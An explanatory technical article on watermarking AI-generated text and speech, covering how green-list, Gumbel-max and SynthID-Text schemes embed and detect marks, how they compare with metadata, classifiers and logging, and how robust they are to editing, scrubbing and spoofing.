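# Watermarking synthetic speech and text: how the schemes work and how far they resist removal

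## What a watermark is and how it differs from labels and AI detectors

A watermark in generative AI is a hidden pattern that a model leaves in the text or sound it produces, so that a program called a detector can recognise the output later. The pattern is in the model's choice of words or, for sound, in changes to the signal that are too small to hear. The detector normally needs a key, the secret number that determines the pattern. Engineers were hiding marks in music and film long before generative AI, but research on marking the output of language models is recent. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, dates most of it to 2023 and after. Text watermarks came into general use in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI adopted them to comply with the EU AI Act.

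A watermark bears only on whether a particular model took part in making a piece of text or audio. A reporter might wonder this about a press release that a press officer had Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, write. A man might wonder it about a phone call in which he hears his daughter asking for money, in a voice that a stranger has cloned from recordings of her.

The reporter cannot tell from a positive result whether Claude wrote the release or heavily edited it, a limit that Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) acknowledges. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a release drafted by a human could pick up the mark when Claude merely cleans it up or translates it. The warning is right about translation, since Claude chooses every word, but mostly wrong about proofreading, because correcting a few commas gives the detector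 almost nothing to find. The reporter learns even less from a negative result, because a person or another company's model with a different key may have written the release, or the passage may be too short for the detector to find the mark.

The father is worse off because he would have to record the call and find the detector for the voice generator the caller used. That generator would also have to be one that marks its speech. Even then, OpenAI warns that a short or heavily modified audio clip can show no signal. Detecting a mark would give him strong evidence that the voice is synthetic, but failing to detect one would not show that the caller is his daughter.

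### Watermarks, metadata, classifiers and logs

People use the word "watermark" loosely. In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) reviewed 49 American and European policy documents and found that the word sometimes meant only hidden patterns, sometimes hidden patterns and file labels, and sometimes any method of tracing content. It can also mean a visible badge, like the small ghost Snapchat puts on its AI images. This loose usage is harmful because the methods have different requirements and fail under different conditions.

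The provider has to add a hidden text watermark while the model is generating the text, because the pattern consists of the model's word choices. Detecting it later requires the key and enough text, but usually not the model. Bergmann (2026), in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know*, points out that there are no invisible characters to find and delete. The watermark therefore survives copying and pasting. Replacing the words destroys it. Anthropic expects some of it to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite.

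Signed metadata is a label attached to a file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls its labels Content Credentials. The provider's software computes a hash of the content, a short string that changes if anyone alters the content, and puts it next to a statement such as "AI-generated". It then signs both with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but they have to rely on the signer's honesty for the statement to be true. Serra, Araz and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content*, the Commission's companion study on sound, stress that the signature establishes only who signed the statement and that nobody has changed it since.

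A credential can hold far more detail than a watermark, but it has to be attached to a file and is easily lost. Copying text out of a PDF leaves the credential behind. Compressing a recording changes its bytes and breaks the link to the signature. Social media platforms routinely strip metadata from uploads, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026). A telephone call delivers no file, so the father could not use a credential even if the voice generator had issued one. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives this fragility as the reason for using both methods on the same content, with metadata for the detail and a watermark for when the metadata is gone.

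Classifiers, which most people call "AI detectors", need no cooperation from the provider. Some learn from large collections of human and machine writing. Others use a language model to measure how probable each word in the text was, on the assumption that machines tend to pick likely words more often than people do. According to Anthropic, the habits such software can detect include overuse of the construction "this isn't [X], it's [Y]" and of the word "quietly". Speech classifiers detect faint regularities that a particular generator leaves in the sound, such as unnatural smoothness at some frequencies.

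Those habits are unintentional, and nothing ensures that they persist. Paraphrasing hides them in text, and shifting the pitch or re-encoding the file can hide them in speech. A new model may not have them. Puccetti also reports that text classifiers do well on curated test sets but noticeably worse in real use. A watermark's designer knows what pattern to look for and can calculate how often unmarked text would match it by chance. The builder of a classifier can only estimate its error rate from sample texts, and that estimate may not hold for texts unlike the samples. Even when a classifier correctly reports "AI", it doesn't identify the origin, a distinction that *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google's paper on its image watermark, emphasizes. But when a cloner uses a generator that neither watermarks nor logs its output, a classifier is the only one of these tools that can provide any information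 about the call.

In logging, the provider keeps a copy of everything its model writes and, when somebody submits a passage, searches those copies for anything similar enough. This needs no change to the text and still works after small edits. But the provider has to store every user's output, which is hard to reconcile with the right to erasure in EU privacy law, and outsiders depend on the provider to run the search. The search can also miss a passage that has been thoroughly paraphrased, because its similarity to the original may fall below the threshold, and it can't match a passage whose record has been deleted.

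For sound, a provider can store fingerprints instead of recordings. A traditional fingerprint records the time and pitch of the strongest energy peaks, and their positions relative to one another. Those peaks tend to survive noise and compression. Serra and colleagues note that fingerprinting can recognise only audio already in the database.

### How a language model picks the next word

A text watermark can be hidden in the way a language model generates tokens, which are pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities.

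Anthropic illustrates word choice with the unfinished sentence "The weather today was cold and…". Claude's real probabilities for the next word aren't public, but Every's *Claude's Text Watermark, Explained* (2026) gives "overcast" an illustrative 55%. Suppose the rest is split between "grey" at 30%, "windy" at 10% and "damp" at 5%, which are invented figures. The software generates a random number between 0 and 1. Below 0.55, the word is "overcast". From 0.55 to 0.85 it is "grey", from 0.85 to 0.95 "windy", and above that "damp". The model adds the chosen word to the text and computes new probabilities for the next one.

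A text watermark is added as the language model picks each word. The scheme can raise the probabilities of a secret set of words, or it can leave the probabilities alone and replace the random number used to pick the word with one computed from a secret key and the last few words. Both methods need more than one plausible next word. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word is "Mathematica", and a scheme that forced any other word would introduce an error.

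Entropy measures how open the choice is. For possible next tokens with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, it is

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of exactly one bit, and a certainty has none. The weather sentence, with the odds above, comes to about 1.54 bits. If "Mathematica" has 99% and a single rival has the remaining 1%, the Newton sentence comes to about 0.08 bits. By this measure it takes some nineteen words as forced as "Mathematica" to offer as much room as one word about the weather.

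So the same scheme can work well on one text and hardly at all on another of the same length. A press release has many choices between near-synonyms, computer code has far fewer, and the answer to "2 + 2 =" has none. Length also matters, because each open choice adds only a little evidence of a watermark. In the studies Puccetti surveyed, the shortest test passages are generally 30 to 50 words long, since performance drops sharply below that.

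### How a computer holds speech

Sound is a rapid variation in air pressure. A microphone turns it into a varying voltage, and the recording device measures that voltage at regular intervals. The number of measurements per second is the sampling rate, which is 8,000 on a traditional digital telephone line and 44,100 on a CD. Plotting the measurements in order gives the waveform, the jagged line that audio editing programs display.

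The sampling rate also limits pitch, because a recording can hold only frequencies below half its sampling rate. A telephone line that takes 8,000 samples a second therefore loses everything above 4,000 vibrations a second. If a voice generator had put its watermark above that limit, the watermark would not have reached the father's telephone.

A spectrogram is a picture of the same sound. A program cuts the waveform into overlapping slices, each a few hundredths of a second long, and measures the energy in each slice at each frequency. Time runs from left to right, frequency runs from bottom to top, and brightness shows energy. A vowel appears as a stack of bright bands, and an "s" as a haze towards the top. Many speech generators produce a spectrogram first, then use another network, called a vocoder, to turn it into a waveform.

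A neural codec is a trained network that compresses sound into a smaller set of numbers and rebuilds the sound from them. For example, it might represent one second of good-quality speech, which has 24,000 samples, as 75 groups of eight whole numbers, or 600 numbers. The rebuilt speech sounds much the same, though almost every sample has a different value. Some generators produce speech directly as these numbers, much as a language model produces text as tokens, and a designer can put a watermark in them too. But codecs can also remove watermarks, because they save space by discarding details that listeners won't miss, which can include an inaudible watermark.

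Speech offers much more room for a watermark than text. One second of telephone speech contains perhaps two or three words but 8,000 samples, nearly all of which could shift slightly without anyone hearing a difference. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) describes audio as relatively easy to watermark because of its high entropy, and text as harder. But speech is also altered more than text on its way to its audience, so a mark that is easy to add may still be hard to preserve.

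### What a scheme has to achieve, and against whom

A watermark commonly has to meet five requirements. It should be unnoticeable to readers and listeners. It should be detectable, so that the detector finds it in marked material and seldom reports it in anything else. It should also survive handling, be hard to forge, and require little computation. The last requirement is the easiest to meet for text. Anthropic reports that watermarking has a negligible effect on speed and adds no extra tokens.

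Making a watermark hard to remove conflicts with making it hard to forge. If a watermarked 400-word press release by Claude contains the sentence "The company will not close the Leeds plant", somebody can delete the word "not". Any watermark that survives ordinary editing will survive this, so the detector will still link the text to Claude even though it now says the opposite of what Claude wrote. The designer could make the watermark break at the slightest change, as a digital signature does, but then fixing a typo would also destroy it. Puccetti found no method that resists both removal and forgery. Adding a signed credential to the watermarked document doesn't solve the problem, because the person who deletes "not" can delete the credential first.

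How much this matters depends on who handles the text or recording. Ordinary users have no interest in the watermark and may not know it exists. A press officer might shorten a paragraph, or someone might forward a voice message through an app that compresses it. Any damage to the watermark is accidental, and a designer can predict most of it.

Someone who deliberately removes a watermark, which researchers call scrubbing, wants the detector to fail while the text stays readable or the voice stays convincing. Fábrega and colleagues list "honest" robustness and "adversarial" robustness as separate properties, and a scheme can be strong in the first but weak in the second. Audio watermarking began with the more modest of these aims. Serra and colleagues quote its traditional motto, "Keep Honest People Honest", which means a moderate level of security, far short of the guarantees of cryptography.

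The forger wants the detector to find the watermark in material that the model did not produce. The person who deleted "not" from the press release did this without any technical skill. A more ambitious forger studies enough marked output to learn the pattern, then writes it into text that the model never produced. Researchers call both spoofing. It harms the provider, whose model appears to have said something it did not, or the author of a genuine text that now looks machine-made. Making the mark tougher does not prevent spoofing, and it helps the first kind of forger because the mark is more likely to survive the edit.

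## Marking text by favouring a secret list of words

The first text watermarks were edits to finished text. In *The Hiding Virtues of Ambiguity*, Topkara, Topkara and Atallah hid a message by swapping words for synonyms sorted into two groups, one for 0 and one for 1, so that "large" in place of "big" might record a 1. Such edits carry only one or two bits per sentence, according to *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025). Further random swaps scramble the message, as *Adversarial Watermarking Transformer* (2020) points out, even if the person making them doesn't know the code. Other schemes change characters. *Embarrassingly Simple Text Watermarks* (2023) replaces ordinary spaces with a similar-looking space character. In *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested look-alike and invisible characters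 in 40 language varieties. Copying and pasting can strip out the invisible ones, and software that standardises look-alikes and deletes invisible characters erased the mark in every variety. In April 2025 the education company Rumi found unusual spaces in long answers from two OpenAI models. Readers took them for a watermark, but OpenAI said they were a side effect of training.

All these marks are easy to remove because the text reads just as well without them. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) put the mark into the model's choice of words as it generates text, so there is no unmarked original to restore. Their scheme is usually known as the green list.

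### How the green list works

A language model's probabilities start out as raw scores, called logits, and the green list acts on those scores. For each new token, the software does the following:

1. It combines the key with the seed window, the last few tokens of the text, to produce a number. In the original experiments the window is a single token.
2. It uses that number to start a pseudorandom generator, which splits the vocabulary in two. A fraction *g* of the tokens is "green" and the rest are "red". The same key and the same window always give the same split.
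3. It adds a constant, δ (delta), to the score of every green token.
4. It converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token as usual.

A token's probability is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score, so adding δ multiplies the weight of each green token by *e*^δ. The software then rescales everything to add up to 100%. If the green tokens together had probability *G* beforehand, a green token with probability *p* ends up with

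*p e*^δ / (*G e*^δ + 1 − *G*)

and a red one with *p* / (*G e*^δ + 1 − *G*).

Take the unfinished sentence about cold weather again, cut down to three possible words, and suppose that only "grey" is green:

| Next word | Colour | No watermark | δ = 1 | δ = 2 | δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | red | 50% | 33% | 17% | 1.1% |
| grey | green | 30% | 54% | 76% | 98.5% |
| windy | red | 20% | 13% | 7% | 0.4% |

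If the preceding word or the key were different, "overcast" might be green and "grey" red. A reader sees a sentence about grey weather but not the colours assigned to its words.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues began with a stricter rule that banned red tokens altogether. Text written under this rule is very easy to detect. When half the vocabulary is green, a human writer picks a red token about half the time, so the chance of avoiding red for 16 tokens in a row is 1 in 65,536. But the rule would stop the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack" whenever "Obama" was red.

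With a constant δ, the model can still write "Obama" after "Barack" when "Obama" is red. If the word has a probability of 99.9%, δ = 2 lowers that to 99.3% at worst. The chance of a wrong word then rises from 0.1% to as much as 0.7%, which hardly matters in a news story but can matter a good deal in a computer program. Such a predictable word also carries almost no evidence of a watermark. Averaged over all the ways of colouring "Obama" and a single rival, the chosen word is green 50.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the three weather words, the average is 76%.

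### Counting the green tokens

The detector doesn't need the prompt. It uses the key to rebuild the green list at each position from the tokens before it, and counts how many tokens are green. In an unmarked text of *T* tokens it should find about *gT*, give or take a standard deviation of √(*T g* (1 − *g*)). The score is the distance from that expectation, measured in standard deviations:

*z* = (green count − *gT*) / √(*T g* (1 − *g*))

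Suppose the reporter's press release has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green, and the detector counts 130 green tokens. Unmarked text of that length would average 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. So *z* = 30 / 7.07 = 4.24, and the p-value is about 0.00001, meaning that about one in 100,000 unmarked releases would score that high. A release half as long with the same 65% share of green tokens has a *z* of 3 and a p-value of about 0.001. At a constant share, *z* grows with the square root of the length.

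Real marked text can contain many more than 130 green tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had OPT-1.3B, a small language model from Meta, continue news-like texts for 200 tokens with *g* = 0.5 and δ = 2, and found 159.5 green tokens on average. With the threshold at *z* = 4, where the theoretical false positive rate is 3 in 100,000, they detected 98.4% of the marked texts. They saw no false positives in that run, but the theoretical rate predicts almost none in a sample of about 500 texts. Most of the texts that the detector missed had low entropy. In one, the model continued a sports report by reproducing a player's quotation almost word for word from memory, and *z* was −1.13.

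The p-value assumes that the tokens' colours are independent of one another, and repetition breaks this assumption. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", it is green every time, so a human-written article that uses the full name thirty times has thirty green tokens from one random colour assignment. Counting each pair only once avoids this. The formula also treats the count as normally distributed, and *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports more false positives than that approximation predicts. Fernandez and colleagues calculate the p-value from the exact binomial distribution instead.

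### Choosing the settings

A larger δ makes the mark easier to detect but the text less like what the model would otherwise have written. With half the vocabulary green and the threshold at *z* = 4, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected the mark in 76.7% of watermarked texts for δ = 1, 98.4% for δ = 2 and 99.6% for δ = 5. Raising δ from 2 to 5 added only 1.2 percentage points, while in the weather example it almost eliminates "overcast". For texts of this length δ = 2 seems the better choice, though a provider that wanted to mark very short texts might prefer a larger δ.

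A smaller green list makes each green token stronger evidence, because unmarked text contains fewer of them. If very many words are equally likely at each step of a long text, δ = 2 raises the share of green tokens from 50% to 88% when *g* is 0.5, and from 25% to 71% when *g* is 0.25. After 25 tokens, *z* averages about 3.8 in the first case and 5.3 in the second. But a short list more often leaves out every suitable word, and a small δ then has little effect. That is probably why the larger list did slightly better at δ = 1 (76.7% against 72.9%) and slightly worse at δ = 2 (98.4% against 99.4%). In a follow-up, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues used *g* = 0.25 and δ = 2 for most of their experiments, because this combination makes the watermark very easy to detect with little loss of quality.

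A longer seed window makes the green lists harder to discover but the watermark easier to damage by editing. With a window of one token, each word has a single green list for the next token, so an outsider with enough marked text could work out which words follow "the" more often than they should. A two-token window and a vocabulary of 50,000 give 2.5 billion different lists, far too many to tabulate. But changing a word then also disturbs the lists for the next two tokens, or the next five with a five-token window. The original paper therefore recommends a window of two or three tokens.

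It also describes a way to use a wide window without most of that damage. The colour of a candidate token can depend on the candidate itself and on one token from the window, which the keyed function selects. Changing a word in a window of *h* tokens then alters a later token's colour only one time in *h*. The follow-up tested a version with a window of four. The software must work out each candidate's colour separately, so generating text takes more computation.

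### One list for everything

At the other extreme, the Unigram scheme uses no window. Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023), who proposed it in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, split the vocabulary once and use the same green list at every position. Replacing a word can therefore change only that word's colour. With a one-token window, a replacement can also change the colour of the next word, so replacing every other word would leave the detector with no intact pair to check. Zhao and colleagues proved that Unigram tolerates about twice as many edits as the one-token version.

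The drawback is that the list is much easier to learn. Every green word becomes more common throughout the model's output, so an outsider can look for green words by comparing word frequencies with those of ordinary text, without sorting them by the preceding word. Zhao and colleagues call this a "robustness-learnability tradeoff" and favour robustness. They argue that an attacker without access to the unmarked model would struggle to use what can be learned, and that the provider can change the list from time to time. Changing it limits how much marked text an attacker can collect under one list, but the provider must then keep the old lists and test each text against all of them.

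A fixed list also makes the score depend more on the subject of the text. Suppose a human-written press release of 200 tokens names the company twenty times, and the name is a single green token. The expected green count is then 110 instead of 100, which raises the expected *z* from 0 to about 1.4. Counting each distinct pair of tokens only once wouldn't help, since the name is green whatever precedes it. Zhao and colleagues instead raise the threshold for repetitive texts, by an amount that the detector can calculate from the text alone.

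### Distortion

All these versions change the model's word probabilities, which researchers call distortion. The changes don't cancel out over many keys, even when *g* = 0.5 and every word is green as often as it is red. Averaged over all eight ways of colouring the three weather words, δ = 2 turns 50%, 30% and 20% into about 46%, 31% and 23%, whereas a distortion-free scheme would leave the averages unchanged. "Overcast" was already likely, so it gains less when it is green than it loses when it is red. The mark therefore makes the model's most likely word a little rarer and less likely words a little more common.

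Zhao and colleagues proved that no token's probability can rise or fall by more than a factor of *e*^δ at each step, which is 7.4 for δ = 2. A change of that size matters little in a choice between "grey" and "overcast", but it could raise the chance of a mistake from 1% to about 7%.

Readers of ordinary prose don't seem to notice the watermark. Zhao and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate 100 marked and 100 unmarked passages from 1 to 5, and the averages were 3.665 and 3.660. The sample is too small to rule out a difference of a tenth of a point, but a serious loss of fluency would have shown. Perplexity, which rises as a text becomes less predictable to a language model, is a more sensitive measure. In *MorphMark*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured 10.48 for unmarked text from OPT-1.3B and 11.50 for text marked with the plain green list. However, two schemes designed to be distortion-free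 scored 11.59 and 11.50 in the same test, although their text should on average be as predictable as unmarked text. Differences of a few tenths between schemes therefore don't prove much.

Watermarking can break computer code. *Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the model was about to write "sum" after "return". "Sum" was red and "mean" was green, so the software chose "mean" and the program failed. In the paper's tests, the code-writing model StarCoder solved 33.4% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, without a watermark and 25.3% with one strong enough for reliable detection. On DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, its success rate fell from 26.3% to 8.6%.

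### Sparing the forced words

Lee and colleagues' remedy, SWEET, leaves the forced words alone by applying the green list only at positions where the entropy is above a threshold. The detector also skips the low-entropy tokens, so they don't dilute the count. On HumanEval, SWEET had a success rate of 32.6% and detected 83.5% of the marked programs, compared with 25.3% and 65.2% for the plain list. The false positive rate was below 5% in both cases. If the threshold is too high, too few marked tokens are left to count.

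Unlike the plain green list, SWEET requires the detector to run a language model over the text, usually without the prompt, to re-estimate the entropies and decide which tokens to skip. Lee and colleagues report that detection still works without the prompt and with a smaller model than the original. The benefit also seems to depend on the material. On ordinary web text, Wang and colleagues measured a perplexity of 11.51 for SWEET, no better than the plain list. Fernandez and colleagues had models watermark passages from Dickens while rewording them, and found that skipping low-entropy tokens at detection brought only modest gains. On code, they found that strengthening the mark reduced success rates faster with SWEET and the plain list than with other schemes, and that no scheme combined a high success rate with a high detection rate.

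MorphMark, by Wang and colleagues, varies the strength of the push without needing a model at detection. The strength depends on *G*, the total probability of the green tokens before the push. When *G* is high, good green words are available, so a strong push does little harm. When *G* is low, a strong push would force the model towards poor words, so the software pushes gently, and hardly at all below a cut-off. In a simple version of the rule, the green share rises from *G* to *G* + *G*(1 − *G*). If only "grey" is green, the share rises from 30% to 51%, compared with 76% at δ = 2. If "overcast" is green too, it rises from 80% to 96%, almost the same as at δ = 2. If the only green word is an alternative to "Obama" with a probability of 0.1%, the cut-off leaves that probability almost unchanged. The detector counts green tokens and computes *z* as before. In the OPT-1.3B test, three versions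 of MorphMark had perplexities between 11.24 and 11.36, slightly better than the plain list's 11.50, and all three detected every marked text at a false positive rate of 1%.

Other designers change the lists instead of how strongly the green words are favoured. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands* (2026) mentions schemes that put near-synonyms on opposite lists, so that when "overcast" is red, "grey" is likely to be green. Others give the two lists roughly equal probability. These measures reduce distortion but don't necessarily remove it. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) still class both SWEET and MorphMark as distorting, because both make some words more likely than the model did.

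## Marking text by replacing the sampler's random numbers

The green list and its refinements alter the model's probabilities. In autumn 2022 Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, worked out how to mark text by changing only the random numbers used to pick each word. He described the idea that November in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* but never published a paper on it. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* (2026), he recalls that by the time he started writing one, other researchers had taken up the idea and gone beyond it. He traces both Google's text watermark and Claude's to his scheme.

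*Keyrings and TextOrca*, the French company Mistral's paper on its own watermark, explains the principle with coin tosses. Instead of tossing a coin, someone computes a series of heads and tails from a secret number. To everyone else, the series looks like tosses of a fair coin. The person with the secret number can recompute the series and check whether the two match. A real coin would match twelve tosses in a row only once in 4,096 tries.

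Words are harder to mark than coin flips because their probabilities keep changing. When "grey" covered the range from 0.55 to 0.85, a random number of 0.7 produced "grey", but after another prompt the same number might produce "windy". The detector has the finished text but not the prompt, so it can't work out the probabilities or tell which word a given number should have produced. When a reader of his blog raised this difficulty, Aaronson replied that it was the main technical problem his scheme had solved. The scheme computes a separate number for every candidate word from the key, the seed window and the word itself. The detector can then recompute the number for each word in the text without knowing how likely that word was.

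### Gumbel-max sampling

Suppose first that all the candidates are equally likely. Each has a keyed number *R* between 0 and 1, and the software picks the candidate with the largest *R*. The choice looks random without the key, but anyone who has it can check whether the words in a text have larger numbers than expected by chance.

If some candidates are less likely than others, the software has to handicap them. Aaronson explained the rule to the podcast AXRP (2023): pick the candidate with the largest *R*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the model's probability for it. Let "overcast" have a probability of 0.6 and an *R* of 0.5, and "grey" a probability of 0.4 and an *R* of 0.7. Then

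overcast: 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.315

grey: 0.7^(1/0.4) = 0.410

and the software writes "grey". If the *R* for "grey" had been 0.6, its result would have been 0.279, and "overcast" would have won despite having the smaller *R*. The handicap is severe for very unlikely words. At a probability of 1%, the rule raises *R* to the hundredth power, which shrinks even 0.95 to 0.006.

For two words, we can check that the handicap preserves the model's probabilities. "Overcast" wins when the *R* for "grey" is below *x*^(2/3), where *x* is the *R* for "overcast". Since *R* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, this happens with probability *x*^(2/3). Averaged over all values of *x* from 0 to 1, this comes to 1/(1 + 2/3), or 0.6, the probability the model gave to "overcast".

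Sander and colleagues set out the proof for any number of words. If *R* is uniform, −ln *R* behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens on average once a minute. Dividing it by *p* gives the waiting time for an event that happens on average *p* times a minute. The word with the largest *R*^(1/*p*) has the shortest wait. Because the events are independent and their rates add up to 1, each word's chance of coming first equals its rate, *p*. The method's name comes from an equivalent recipe, which adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each probability and takes the maximum.

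### The score and its distribution

The detector recomputes *R* for every token in the text and adds up the results:

*S* = sum of −ln(1 − *R*)

The logarithm gives the most weight to numbers close to 1. An *R* of 0.5 contributes 0.69, and one of 0.99 contributes 4.61. This is useful because an unlikely word usually needs a high *R* to win. The winner's *R* averages 1/(1 + *p*), which is 0.67 for a word with 50% probability and 0.91 for one with 10%.

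In unmarked text, *R* is independent of the choice of words, so each token adds 1 to the score on average. The total for *T* tokens follows a Gamma(*T*, 1) distribution, with a mean of *T* and a standard deviation of √*T*. The p-value is the share of that distribution above the observed score. As with the green list, the detector should count a repeated phrase only once.

In marked text, a word with probability *p* contributes on average 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*, where *n* = 1/*p* (a standard extension of the sum covers values of *n* that aren't whole). That is 1.5 for a probability of 50% and 2.93 for 10%. At 99% it is 1.006, hardly different from unmarked text. Sander and colleagues give a lower bound for the expected total:

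*T* + (π²/6 − 1) *E*, or about *T* + 0.645 *E*

Here *E* is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over the chosen tokens, a measure of the text's entropy. A word with a probability of 1 adds nothing to *E*, and a text made up only of such words has an expected score of *T*, the same as unmarked text. The bound is loose, especially for unlikely words. For a single word with a probability of 10%, it is only 1.15, less than half the true average score.

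A choice between three words with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% adds 1.78 to the score on average. If 50 of the 200 tokens in the reporter's press release are choices like this and the rest are forced, the expected score is about 239, compared with 200 for unmarked text. A score of 239 has a p-value of about 0.004. For a release four times as long with the same mix, the expected score is about 957, compared with 800 for unmarked text, and the p-value is below one in ten million.

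The gap in detection score between marked and unmarked text grows in proportion to the text's length and roughly in proportion to its average entropy, while random variation grows only with the square root of the length. The number of tokens needed for detection therefore grows as one over the square of the average entropy, according to a theorem Aaronson described to AXRP, so halving the entropy quadruples the length required. OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner built a prototype, in which a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal.

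In Gumbel-max sampling, the keyed numbers are the only source of chance, so a user who repeats a prompt under the same key always gets the same answer. Aaronson suggested mixing keyed choices with truly random ones. Two schemes from 2026 use several keys instead. TextSeal, by Sander and colleagues, switches between two at random, while Mistral's scheme picks from a larger hidden set for each request. All three approaches make the answers more varied but reduce detection power.

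### A tournament between candidate words

SynthID-Text, from Google DeepMind, keeps some ordinary randomness in every choice. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe it as a knockout tournament. With *m* rounds, which they call layers, the software does the following for each new token:

1. It computes a seed from the key and the last four tokens. From the seed it gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round, with equal chances.
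2. It draws 2^*m* candidates according to the model's probabilities. A likely word may appear many times.
3. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the candidate with the higher score for that round goes through, and a coin toss settles ties.
4. It pairs the winners again and compares their scores for the next round, until only one candidate is left. That candidate becomes the next token.

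Here is a set of scores for three rounds:

| Candidate | Probability | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| grey | 30% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| windy | 20% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the eight draws give four copies of "overcast" and two each of "grey" and "windy". In the first round, one "grey" beats an "overcast" and the other beats a "windy". Another match pairs two copies of "overcast", so one of them must go through, and the last "overcast" wins a coin toss against the other "windy". The second round pairs each "grey" with an "overcast". All four score 1, and the coin tosses send one "grey" and one "overcast" to the final, which "overcast" wins by 1 to 0.

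The winning word, "overcast", has scores of 0, 1 and 1. It got through the first round with a 0 because it appeared often enough among the candidates to be paired with itself, and because it won a tie by chance. No single round decides the outcome, but over many tokens the winners' scores are higher than they would be by chance.

### How one round changes the probabilities

Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds. Running every round by sampling would take more than a billion draws for each token, but the software can instead calculate how each round changes the probabilities.

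Let *p* be a word's probability before the round, *g* its score, and *G* the average score, which equals the total probability of the words that score 1. A match has two places and the word can win from either, so its chance of being the winner is 2*p* times its chance of beating a randomly drawn opponent. That opponent scores 1 with probability *G*.

- If the word scores 1, it ties with an opponent that scores 1 and beats any other. Its chance of winning the match is *G*/2 + (1 − *G*), or 1 − *G*/2.
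- If the word scores 0, it loses to an opponent that scores 1 and ties with any other. Its chance is (1 − *G*)/2.

Multiplying by 2*p* gives *p*(2 − *G*) in the first case and *p*(1 − *G*) in the second. A single formula covers both, and *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) states the rule in this form:

*p*′ = *p*(1 + *g* − *G*)

In the first round of the example only "grey" scores 1, so *G* is 0.3. "Overcast" falls to 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, "grey" rises to 0.3 × 1.7 = 0.51, and "windy" falls to 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The next round starts from these new probabilities and uses its own scores:

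| Candidate | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 50% | 35% | 40% | 63% |
| grey | 30% | 51% | 58% | 34% |
| windy | 20% | 14% | 2% | 3% |

The software then draws the next token at random from the last column.

The rule is called distortion-free because it leaves each word's probability unchanged on average over keys, even though a single key can move "grey" from 30% to 51%. One round can score three words in eight equally likely ways. These give "overcast" probabilities of 50%, 75%, 35%, 40%, 60%, 65%, 25% and 50%, which average 50%. In the formula, *g* and *G* both average one half over all keys, so they cancel and leave *p*.

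The simple version of MorphMark would follow the same formula, but its cut-off for unlikely green words spoils the cancellation.

The cancellation also depends on having two candidates in each match. Dathathri and colleagues offer a "distortionary" setting with more than two, which strengthens the mark. With three candidates, a single round raises the probability of "grey" to 66%, compared with 51% with two. Averaged over the eight ways of scoring, the probabilities become 48.5%, 30.6% and 20.9%, so the most likely word becomes slightly less likely, as it does with the green list. Google uses the two-candidate version in its Gemini chatbot, after a trial on live traffic found no significant difference in how users rated the answers.

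### Reading the scores back

The simplest detector for SynthID-Text takes the mean of every token's scores across all rounds. In unmarked text, each score is effectively a fair coin toss between 0 and 1. A text of 200 tokens with 30 rounds has 6,000 scores, of which about 3,000 should be 1, with a standard deviation of about 39.

How far marked text exceeds one half depends on the collision probability *C*, the chance that two draws from the model's probabilities produce the same word. When they do, the winner has a score of 1 half the time. When they produce different words, at least one of them scores 1 three times out of four. The winner's expected score is therefore

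*C*/2 + 3(1 − *C*)/4 = (3 − *C*)/4

For the weather words, *C* is 0.38 and the expected first-round score is 0.655. For a forced word, *C* is 1 and the expected score is 0.5, so the tournament leaves no evidence.

Each round also tends to use up some of the entropy. In the example, *C* rises from 0.38 to 0.51 in three rounds. After enough rounds, one word has nearly all the probability, and the scores from further rounds are noise. Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026) prove in *On Google’s SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System* that as rounds are added, detection by the mean score first improves, then worsens until the detector flags marked text no more often than unmarked text.

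One remedy is to give the early rounds more weight. The gain may be small, since *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) describes the weighted score's performance as very close to the plain score's.

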